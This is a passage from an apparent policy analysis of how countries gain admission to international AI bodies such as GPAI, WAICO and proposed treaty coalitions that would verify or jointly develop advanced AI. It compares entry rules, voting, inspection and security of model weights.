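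The merger took effect in July 2024 and made every OECD country a member. Sixteen of them had not belonged to GPAI and joined without applying. Members from outside the OECD kept their seats, and under the note they are to have "equal footing" in every decision, including decisions on new members. Senegal can therefore block an applicant just as the United States can. Argentina has a full vote in GPAI, although it has no vote in the OECD committees reviewing its accession.

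Any other country has to apply. OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists three conditions, which a country must continue to meet after it joins:

- adhering to the OECD Recommendation on AI
- showing that it plays a proactive role, at home and abroad, in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights
- showing that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute.

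Members also pay €20,000 a year, about a hundredth of what Ireland pays as an associate member of CERN. An interested country emails the secretariat and, if a preliminary examination goes well, may get an application form. The members see the completed form exactly as submitted, and may let the applicant take part in meetings while they decide. Once all the members agree, the applicant joins by exchanging letters with the OECD.

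The first condition, adherence to the Recommendation, is easy to check. The Recommendation was adopted in 2019 and sets out principles for trustworthy AI, such as transparency and accountability. Peru and Romania, which are outside the OECD, adhered to it at the start but do not belong to GPAI, so adherence alone does not make a country a member.

The human rights condition is vague enough to justify almost any decision. Since the merger, GPAI has grown from 44 countries to 46 by admitting Malta and Saudi Arabia. Human rights organisations regularly criticise Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, so the members can't be applying the condition very strictly.

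GPAI passes the first test of contestability, because its criteria are public, but does poorly on the others. Its published rules set no deadline for a decision, do not require members to explain a refusal and offer no appeal. Outsiders have no say over the criteria, though the members can agree to let them attend as observers, who may speak but not decide.

GPAI's members approve reports and the work programme by consensus, so each new member gains a veto over both. This makes it risky to admit every country that meets the conditions, even though GPAI has few secrets to protect. GPAI could instead promise a permanent observer's seat to any country that adheres to the Recommendation and can nominate experts. Observers could contribute to the work without being able to block it, and members would still decide who gets a vote.

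### Three narrower arrangements

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. In the preamble, the signatories speak of extending their cooperation to other states that share the same values.

The entry rules of the Council of Europe's AI treaty favour states that helped to write it. Council of Europe members, the EU and eleven other states that took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, can sign it. Any other state can join only after the treaty is in force and by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Peru can therefore join by its own decision because it took part in the negotiations, while Indonesia would need the approval of every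 party. Türkiye and Russia gained a similar advantage over later applicants by joining the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) early. However, a state shut out of the AI treaty would lose much less than one shut out of the MTCR, because the treaty consists mainly of obligations that any government can write into its own law.

Government bodies that test advanced AI cooperate through a separate network. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

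A network of this kind has a better reason than GPAI to stay small. Testers sometimes discover how to make a model help with a cyberattack, and members could share such findings only with governments they trust to keep them secret. Members could still publish their entry requirements, such as a competent testing team and secure storage for results. They could also share harmless testing methods with everyone while keeping dangerous findings within the network.

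The United States also leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for AI and computer chips against China. According to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, people see it as a competitor to WAICO. But a supply-chain coalition could offer a much stronger club good than a discussion forum like WAICO, because governments can license exports of advanced chips country by country. Unclear entry terms would also do more harm in such a coalition, because a country waiting for an answer might have to delay building data centres.

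### Fifteen bodies and documents compared

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the entry rules and aims of 15 international AI bodies and documents. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the Shanghai signing, so they had to judge WAICO by China's public statements about it.

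For each case, the study recorded what an entrant needs, such as shared values, technical capability or a location in the right region. It scored how broad the membership is meant to be, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. It also gave one point for each of five signs of formal organisation: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

To measure what each body is for, they scored how strongly its founding text emphasises various principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. They then calculated:

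orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a text puts more weight on rights and safety, and a positive score means it puts more weight on sovereignty and development. A text that fully emphasised development, openness, rights and safety but ignored sovereignty would score 2 − 2 = 0.

| Body or document | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Formality (0–5) |
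|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asian) guide | Region | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
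| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| GPAI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
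| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Entry rules correlate with aims. The four cases that require shared values have an average orientation of −1.25, while the four open to any state average about +1.1. Without the two Chinese cases, the open ones would average +0.5, because the UN and UNESCO combine development with human rights. The eight Western-led cases are also more formal, averaging 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.9 for the other seven.

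Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because they find no established organisation that both puts development first and is open to every state without a test of values. They defend leaving out the International Telecommunication Union, which has universal membership and works to close the digital divide, on the grounds that it is a technical agency within the UN system and not a general body for governing AI. That is fair, but it makes the finding rather narrow, since adding enough conditions will eventually rule out every organisation but one.

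The scores also need to be read with care. The African Union has 55 member states, more than GPAI, but its strategy scores lower on breadth because it is limited to one region. Openness counts towards orientation, so a body that admits everyone and praises openness in its founding text may score highly on both breadth and orientation partly for the same reason. The sample mixes organisations with laws and declarations, including the EU AI Act, which a state can join only by joining the EU. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might score individual cases differently and that they have not formally tested how far coders would agree. They have published their data so that others can test this.

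### How WAICO has gained members

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, most through an ambassador or another diplomat in China. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names the eight as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. His count evidently included the states that signed after 16 July, so signing late has not given them a lower status.

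Signing is only the first step for many governments. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and a spokesman said China was the first to do so. Russia's government has also accepted it, according to the news agency Tatar-Inform.

The WAICO agreement creates a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can give observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. These details come from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. WAICO plans to train officials and engineers, promote joint research, and match countries that need AI technology with suppliers. After the signing, it was still settling its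 leadership and governance.

SESEC reports the claim that any state can join, but does not explain how the Council votes. The voting rule affects whether open membership is safe for the founders. If a simple majority could redirect the organisation, 20 of the 38 members would be enough, and China would have reason to care who joined next. If the Council needed consensus, China could block any change it disliked, but so could every other member, including Dominica.

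WAICO's openness has not been seriously tested, because China had good reason to welcome the states that have signed so far. Even a rule that admits every state can exclude a government if members decide who counts as a state. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China regards it as part of its own territory and is very unlikely to let it join as a state. Kosovo would face similar objections from Serbia and Russia, both members.

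### The predictions and the signatures

Before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would be mainly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that its founding terms would contain no political condition, and that its membership would overlap little with GPAI's.

The first prediction was right. SESEC's list, which was made before the 38th member joined, has 16 countries in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the OECD. The second prediction also looks right, since the agreement cites the UN Charter and respect for sovereignty, and the members range from Brazil, a democracy, to Cuba, a one-party state.

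WAICO also shares few members with GPAI, as only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. If WAICO's 37 members had been drawn at random from the UN's 193, about nine would also belong to GPAI. But the result changes when the countries are divided by OECD membership.

| Group of UN members | Countries | In WAICO | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 38 | 0 | 0% |
| GPAI members outside the OECD | 8 | 3 | 38% |
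| All others | 147 | 34 | 23% |

Among countries outside the OECD, GPAI members were, if anything, more likely than others to join WAICO. Only eight GPAI members are outside the OECD, too few to support a firm conclusion, and one fewer signature would lower the share that joined from 37.5 to 25 per cent. But there is no sign in these figures that GPAI membership keeps a country out of WAICO. The two bodies share few members mainly because most GPAI members are OECD countries, and no OECD country joined WAICO.

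Several WAICO members have ties to Western-led bodies. Brazil and Indonesia are candidates for OECD membership, and Kenya helped found the network of AI safety institutes. These governments apparently see no need to choose between the two groups.

WAICO now has a charter and a defined membership, so its formality score is out of date. Once its Secretariat is working, WAICO would earn at least three points out of five, as many as the UN bodies.

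### Is WAICO a rival?

States that an organisation excludes or outvotes can set up their own to contest its rules, instead of trying to change them only from within. The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this competitive regime creation in a 2014 article, which Guey and colleagues summarise. Setting up a new body takes more effort than moving an issue to another existing one, because the founders have to pay for it and persuade others to join. The patent-rich countries did the latter when they took intellectual property to the WTO. If a new body succeeds, the older one loses some of its influence, because states unhappy with its terms have somewhere else to go.

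China had good reason to found WAICO, because GPAI works from principles that OECD members wrote and the United States could veto a Chinese application. Instead of requiring shared values, WAICO emphasizes sovereignty. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that analysts see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU AI Act and the G7 process. At a UN meeting shortly before the signing, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

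On the other hand, a rival in Morse and Keohane's sense has to contest existing rules, and training engineers in Zambia does not contradict the OECD's principles. WAICO also says it will support the UN's work on AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was speaking diplomatically as a guest, but he would probably have stayed away from a body he thought threatened the UN.

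UA.News reports that China's ambassador in Washington has also invited the United States to join. The invitation is weak evidence of China's intentions, because China could have made it expecting the United States to decline.

Guey and colleagues introduce competitive regime creation as the best way to understand WAICO, but after comparing three interpretations they decide that another fits the evidence best, in which developing countries use WAICO to agree on common positions and then take them to larger forums. But members may have joined for different reasons. China may want to weaken Western influence over AI rules while Togo wants training and cheap software. The idea of a rival body therefore describes China's position better than that of most other members.

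WAICO's next actions would be better evidence than its founding text of whether it competes with existing bodies. If it adopts technical standards that conflict with theirs and helps only countries that use its standards, it will be competing with them, whatever its members intended. SESEC has a similar concern. It notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and that the open structure could lead in practice to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. A country that trains its officials on Chinese systems and builds its public services around them may find it expensive to switch, even if it never formally agreed to a Chinese rule.

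GPAI probably could not have prevented WAICO by admitting China. In GPAI, China would have had one vote among nearly fifty and would have had to adhere to principles it did not write, whereas it founded WAICO, hosts its headquarters and helped to set its agenda. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia joined WAICO even though they already had full votes in GPAI.

Easier entry to GPAI might still have made WAICO less attractive to other countries. A country that has a say in GPAI has less reason to accept another body's standards, even if it joins that body for the training. GPAI has admitted only two countries since the merger, so nobody can tell how many of WAICO's other 34 members would have wanted to join GPAI if entry had been easy.

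A country can easily belong to both GPAI and WAICO because neither demands much of its members. A Brazilian official can help write a GPAI report in Paris and attend a WAICO course in Shanghai without breaking a commitment to either body. Joining both would be harder if membership gave governments access to advanced chips or confidential test results, because governments in each body would worry about what shared members passed to the other.

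## Admission to a coalition that verifies limits on AI

Unlike GPAI, a coalition that verifies limits on AI could withhold advanced AI chips, which most countries badly need. Its members would control the supply and refuse to sell to countries that stayed outside.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition of this kind. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Experts disagree widely about the danger, but a coalition with looser limits would face many of the same problems in admitting new members.

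### What members would open to inspection

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Members could carry out runs below 10²² operations freely. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft would ban larger runs, with possible exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover runs as large as some that companies have already done.

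Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Members would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would have continuous access to the data centres, where they could install cameras and measure power use and network traffic. Before any training run above 10²² operations, a member would also have to show the coalition's staff all the code and data.

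Members would also have to stop research that makes training much more efficient. This is harder to check than chips, because a few people may be able to do it on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, on whistleblowers, and on auditors whom the United States and China would place in high-risk organisations.

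### What the coalition would have to protect

Much of this information could do damage in the wrong hands. A competitor could copy training code, and an enemy could use the register as a list of targets. Someone planning to cheat might learn from inspection findings which sites inspectors watch least closely, and intelligence about a hidden data centre might expose the person who reported it.

The draft sensibly bars inspectors from taking data away from a training site, and it allows military data centres to have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. But the coalition's technical body would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China. A South Korean company's training code could therefore reach the governments of the two countries with its strongest competitors. Scher and colleagues are probably right to expect both powers to insist on checking compliance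 themselves, but the other members would bear much of the burden.

However, restricting access to the findings so tightly makes new members less of a risk. A new partner in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) can attend intelligence briefings from the start, whereas a new member of this coalition would mostly reveal its own secrets and learn few from other members. The coalition may gain the most from admitting the states it trusts least, because even a government that planned to cheat would be easier to watch as a member than as an outsider.

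### A draft without an accession article

Outsiders would have strong reasons to join. Members would normally sell AI chips to each other, but refuse to sell outsiders chips or the equipment to make them. Few outsiders could make their own. In a post about countries that stay out, MIRI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing circuits on them. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though members could stop that too. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from outsiders, which would pressure them much as the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club would.

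The draft goes much further than a climate club, because it allows members to sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort to stop someone from building superintelligence. It also allows only members to own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A country refused admission would therefore have no approved way to keep a large data centre, even if it was willing to obey every rule.

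None of the draft's fifteen articles explains how a state joins after the founding, even though Scher and colleagues want the coalition to include as many countries as possible and MIRI urges the founders to "keep the door open". Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can accede to a treaty that has no accession clause only if the negotiating states agreed to allow it or all the parties later agree to it. Unless the founders agreed in advance to let new states join, every member could veto any applicant, as in the MTCR.

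An accession article could fix this in a few lines. Any state would become a member once it had registered its chips and accepted inspection. The founders would risk little by promising this, because new members could not loosen the limits. Only the Executive Council could amend the agreement, and joining would not give a state a seat on the Council.

### Who could reach the Council

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would approve surprise inspections of suspected sites, appoint the head of the technical body and adopt amendments, all by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect that it may grow to include other states with influence over AI development, but they set no criteria for a seat. Both existing members would have to agree to admit another state, and each new member could veto the next. The Netherlands might bargain for a seat because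 it is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, but most countries have nothing comparable to offer.

Each ordinary member would have a representative in the division that defines restricted research, and the Council could invite some ordinary members to its discussions. Only Council members would have to fund the regular budget. But the Council could ignore any amendment that ordinary members proposed and adopt one that they all opposed. A member that objected could leave only after a year's notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government thinking of joining would therefore have to trust the United States and China to write future rules.

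The consensus rule also weakens inspection. The United States or China could block a surprise inspection on its own territory, and every state that joined the Council would gain the same power. Adding seats would make the coalition fairer but violations easier to hide. The founders could avoid most of this problem by barring Council members from voting on inspections of their own sites, though an ally could still block an inspection for them.

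*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, proposes a Council on which more countries could serve. Five of its 15 seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. All the parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread across regions. Five of the elected seats would be filled each year. If the treaty had 100 parties, each of the 95 without a permanent seat could expect a term about once every 19 years. Any party could block an amendment.

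This treaty would protect ordinary members much better. But a majority of the Council could approve a surprise inspection, so eight countries could send inspectors into an American data centre even if the United States objected. The United States might refuse to join on those terms, and its absence would hurt the coalition far more than an unfair Council would.

### Nuclear inspections without a seat on the Board

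Many states already accept intrusive inspections from a body they do not govern. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires all but five of its 191 parties to accept these checks, known as safeguards. The agency's Board of Governors has only 35 members, so at any time most inspected countries have no seat on it. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with equipment that includes over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

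Taiwan accepts inspection with even less say. It is not a party to the treaty, but it lets the agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. This could bring the world's most important chipmaker under the rules without asking China to recognise Taiwan as a state.

In return for accepting inspections, countries get the treaty's promise of access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are complying. The agency's staff face criminal penalties for leaking confidential information, and many countries take turns on the Board. The 2025 draft would offer chips in place of nuclear technology, but it has no rotating seats and would pass the inspectors' information to two governments. It would be fairer in one respect, because its limits would bind the United States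 and China too, while the nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop some countries that refused inspection from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it and built them despite sanctions.

### Certifying governments instead of counting chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a coalition that would assess governments rather than individual companies or AI projects. A new International AI Organization would certify that a country's regulation of civilian AI met international standards. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. In a stricter version, a country would have to write such trade restrictions into its own law before it could be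 certified, so each newly certified country would close another market to outsiders.

The plan in GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* borrows from bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. A country could fail its assessment because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them. Assessors would mostly need to see laws and enforcement records, so companies could probably keep their training code private. A country that failed could correct the fault and try again.

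But certifying how a country regulates civilian AI would reveal little about a secret military project. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban, since it might cover a shirt whose factory planned its deliveries with software from an uncertified country.

Certifiers would have to compare laws that have little in common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the general-purpose AI they govern, but only the EU and South Korea pair their definition with a numerical trigger. The other 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. With so few numerical thresholds to check, certifiers would have to judge whether differently written laws had the same effect, and members could use that judgement to favour their friends.

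### Starting with or without the superpowers

The 2025 draft depends on the United States and China agreeing to lead. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both might last a couple of years before another country caught up, so a coalition of two would eventually need the rest of the world. They also describe a gradual start, in which the two countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their data centres and most consequential AI systems. Other countries could later join by reporting in the same format.

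When Scher and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. That month, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered another report urging the two governments to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Another proposal is for middle powers, which cannot seriously compete with the superpowers in AI, to found a coalition themselves. The coalition would try to deter every country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Supporters argue that otherwise each middle power may have to ally with one superpower and hope that the winner of the AI race respects its sovereignty.

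As founders, the middle powers would write the rules and hold the first Council seats. They would also have some leverage, because Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory chips are hard to replace. But they could not inspect an American or Chinese data centre without permission, and a superpower could retaliate if they cut off its supplies. They might do better to begin by inspecting one another, then offer the superpowers entry on the same terms. This would give them less control over AI at first, but the superpowers could later join an inspectorate that already had some experience.

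### One applicant and four ways in

Suppose a middle-sized country with one data centre of 100,000 H100s applies to a 20-member coalition that has adopted the draft's limits. The applicant has a border dispute with a neighbour that is already a member. It could cheat by doing a banned training run in its declared data centre or moving some chips to a hidden one. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

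| Chips used to cheat | Share of the applicant's chips | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1% | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1% | 117 days |
| 16 | 0.016% | 2 years |

The declared data centre would be easy to find, because its chips alone would draw 70 megawatts and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. But a violation could take only three hours, so inspectors would have to monitor the site continuously rather than visit once a year. They could also require slow connections between the chips, which would make training large new models impractical but still let people use existing ones.

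A hidden cluster is probably the greater danger. The applicant could reach the limit in 12 days with 1 per cent of its chips at a site satellites could not reliably detect. Inspectors would have to notice the missing chips by comparing serial numbers with sales records, or hear about them from a whistleblower.

| Route | What the applicant discloses | Who can block it | How cheating would come to light |
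|---|---|---|---|
| Committee review | Its laws, chip register and past training runs, to all 20 members | Any member, including the neighbour | Questions and visits before entry, then continuous monitoring |
| Associate status | Its chip register and data centre, to the technical body | The Council | Continuous monitoring from the day it becomes an associate |
| Declared adherence with inspection | The same, under an agreement with the technical body | Nobody can block the declaration, but the Council could block the inspections | Continuous monitoring for as long as the applicant allows it |
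| Automatic entry on a measured condition | Its chip register and sales records, to the inspectors who count the chips | No member, if the inspectors are independent | A full count before entry, then continuous monitoring |

A committee review modelled on the OECD's would be the most thorough option, because it could cover research laws and export controls as well as chips, but it would be far too slow. AI chips typically last only a few years, so if the committees worked at the OECD's pace, a data centre's owner might replace its chips before they approved it. During the review, the site could run without continuous monitoring, and the neighbour could still vote against admission at the end.

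Associate status would let inspectors in sooner. CERN can let an associate pay a tenth of full dues, but an associate of a verification coalition would have to accept every limit and inspection, because inspecting only some of its chips would not be enough. It would lack only a vote and access to other members' confidential information. The coalition could still hold back part of the reward until full membership, for example by letting the associate buy only 20,000 replacement chips a year, as long as inspectors found nothing wrong. The applicant should ask for a deadline for full membership to avoid a wait like Slovenia's at CERN.

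Declared adherence would bypass the neighbour. Inspectors on site could verify adherents' compliance, so this coalition could offer them more than the MTCR does, including chips. But an adherent could stockpile chips and then expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues describe a possible remedy for members that withdraw, which would also work for adherents. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that they stopped working unless several countries kept approving their use. Until such chips exist, the coalition should sell chips only to adherents that accept the same terms for leaving as members do.

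Automatic entry needs a condition that inspectors can measure. The applicant might become a member once inspectors had matched its chips to sales records and found no more than an agreed number missing. This allowance should be a fixed number of chips rather than a percentage of the country's total. At 0.1 per cent, this applicant could lose 100 chips, but a country with a million chips could lose 1,000, which would be enough to reach the limit in 12 days.

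A strict chip count could also keep out an honest country with poor records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so if China were a founder, it might fail the test it imposed on applicants. An independent panel could hear explanations for missing chips, and the founders should have to pass the same count.

Counting chips does not reveal an applicant's research or future plans. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with imported equipment and then withdraws. Their draft would therefore let the Council decide on each transfer of chipmaking equipment after assessing that risk. Discretion does less harm there than in admissions because refusing equipment, unlike refusing membership, would not leave 100,000 chips unmonitored.

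The coalition could combine these routes. The applicant could invite inspectors by declaration on the first day and become a member automatically when they finished counting. It would need the Council's approval only for access to chipmaking equipment or confidential findings. The neighbour could no longer block its admission, but admission would depend heavily on the inspectors. Under the draft, the United States and China choose the head of the technical body, so an applicant that disputed the count would need to be able to appeal to a panel that neither country controlled.

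## Admission to a coalition that develops advanced AI

Admitting a country to a development coalition puts the existing members' secrets at risk, whereas joining a verification coalition mostly exposes the newcomer's own secrets to inspectors. The members' most valuable secrets are their training methods and their model weights, the billions of numbers that hold what a model has learned. If members expel a government, they can cancel its chip orders, but it will still have any weights it has copied. Training methods are even harder to recover, because engineers remember them.

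Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance, over a few years, of stealing whatever any one member holds, independently of the others. If nine members each keep a full copy of the model's weights, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 61 per cent. With twenty members it is about 88 per cent. If the coalition instead keeps one copy at one site and members use the model remotely, the chance stays near 10 per cent however many join, although every extra user adds some risk. The numbers are illustrative, but a coalition can admit more states with less added risk of theft if it doesn't give each of them a copy.

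Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, so an expelled member relying on them would gradually fall behind. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen remains a threat after its successor comes out.

### A European "CERN for AI"

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, contains the most detailed plan for tiers of membership. It proposes a public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, which would need an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The founders would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area (such as Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

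Full members would vote and have access to the models in the laboratory's upper security tier. Partial members would take part only in less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would contribute money, but full members would pay much more. Both would also have to meet criteria set in advance, which might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members.

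Security would also depend on the project. In-house teams would do nearly all the upper-tier work, while universities across Europe could share the rest. A company from a full member could lose access because of ties to an untrusted government, and a university from a non-member could join particular programmes under strict security rules. This is sensible, because a careless company can leak a secret even if it is based in a trusted country.

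The laboratory would release its early models openly. As models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to qualified firms, and eventually it would withhold the most dangerous weights and sell only access to those models. At first, members would have little advantage in using the models, since anyone could download them. Membership would become more valuable as the laboratory withheld more.

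A board of government representatives would make the main strategic decisions. The weight of each country's vote could depend partly on how much it had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. An applicant would deal mainly with one existing member, its "champion", before the members voted on admission. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow the champion idea from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade pact that includes Singapore. Having a champion should make talks quicker, but a country without close ties to any member might struggle to find one.

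Changes to the expansion policy could require separate supermajorities of all full members and of the founders, with the threshold left to negotiation. If the same rule applied to each admission, no single country could block an applicant, whereas any member can at the OECD. But the board would also have to approve each country's representative by supermajority, so members could admit a state and then reject the person it sent.

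The membership rules include penalties, from suspended votes to expulsion for passing on technology without permission, but no procedure for moving from partial to full membership. A partial member would presumably have to apply again, with no assurance that years of good conduct would count. The laboratory could adapt CERN's trial period for future members. It could publish its security standards, such as those for staff vetting and protected buildings, and let a partial member request an audit after two years. A state that passed would become a full member unless a supermajority objected.

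### Horizon Europe and its closed calls

Petropoulos and colleagues favour making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a partnership under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It could accept public and private money and pay competitive salaries. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after it was proposed, whereas a new treaty organisation would probably take years. But non-EU countries generally join such ventures by associating with an EU programme, so their place in the laboratory could depend on their wider relations with the EU.

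Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, already works this way. An associated country pays in, and its universities and companies can then compete for grants. Canada contributed €99.3 million. However, under Article 22(5) of the 2021 Horizon Europe regulation, the EU can limit a call for proposals to organisations in its member states, or in those states and selected others, to protect its "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security".

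In 2021 the European Commission drafted rules that would have kept British, Israeli and Swiss organisations out of quantum and space projects, but it eased the limits on quantum research after protests. A narrower restriction took effect in EuroHPC, where organisations from a participating country outside the EU can join a project only if their country is associated with an EU programme related to that project. The United Kingdom joined EuroHPC in 2024 through Horizon Europe, but it was not associated with Digital Europe, the programme that helps pay for the supercomputers. British organisations could therefore compete for research grants but not for work that only Digital Europe funded.

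The AI laboratory could copy the best feature of this system, which is that each call states its restrictions before anyone applies. A Canadian university can see that a project is closed to it before spending months on a proposal. The grounds for closing a call are much less satisfactory, because almost any advanced technology affects a country's strategic interests.

Associated countries can also lose access because of unrelated disputes. Switzerland lost its place in the programme in 2021 after talks on a broader treaty with the EU collapsed, and did not regain broad access until 2025. If something similar happened while a Swiss team was helping to train a model, the laboratory would lose those researchers, and they would take their knowledge home.

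### A partnership of bridge powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues for a partnership without the superpowers. It is addressed to "bridge powers", which have considerable AI talent and computing power but too little to compete alone. In 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The memo argues that a country without its own frontier models must either depend on foreign models, whose owners can restrict access, or use less AI and grow relatively weaker.

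Bridge powers could share costs that few could bear alone. The memo projects that the hardware for a leading training cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion. It also notes that the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI company, expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, so the projections may well be too low.

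Under the memo's proposal, participants would range from founding members to research partners. They could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and their licensing rights could depend on how much they gave. This would help countries with little cash, since one with cheap electricity might host a data centre. But the memo leaves the founders to decide who can join and whether to license, host or openly release the models. That freedom may help them reach a deal, but a country outside the first negotiations can't tell what it would have to do to join, and the founders would have little reason to decide in its favour later.

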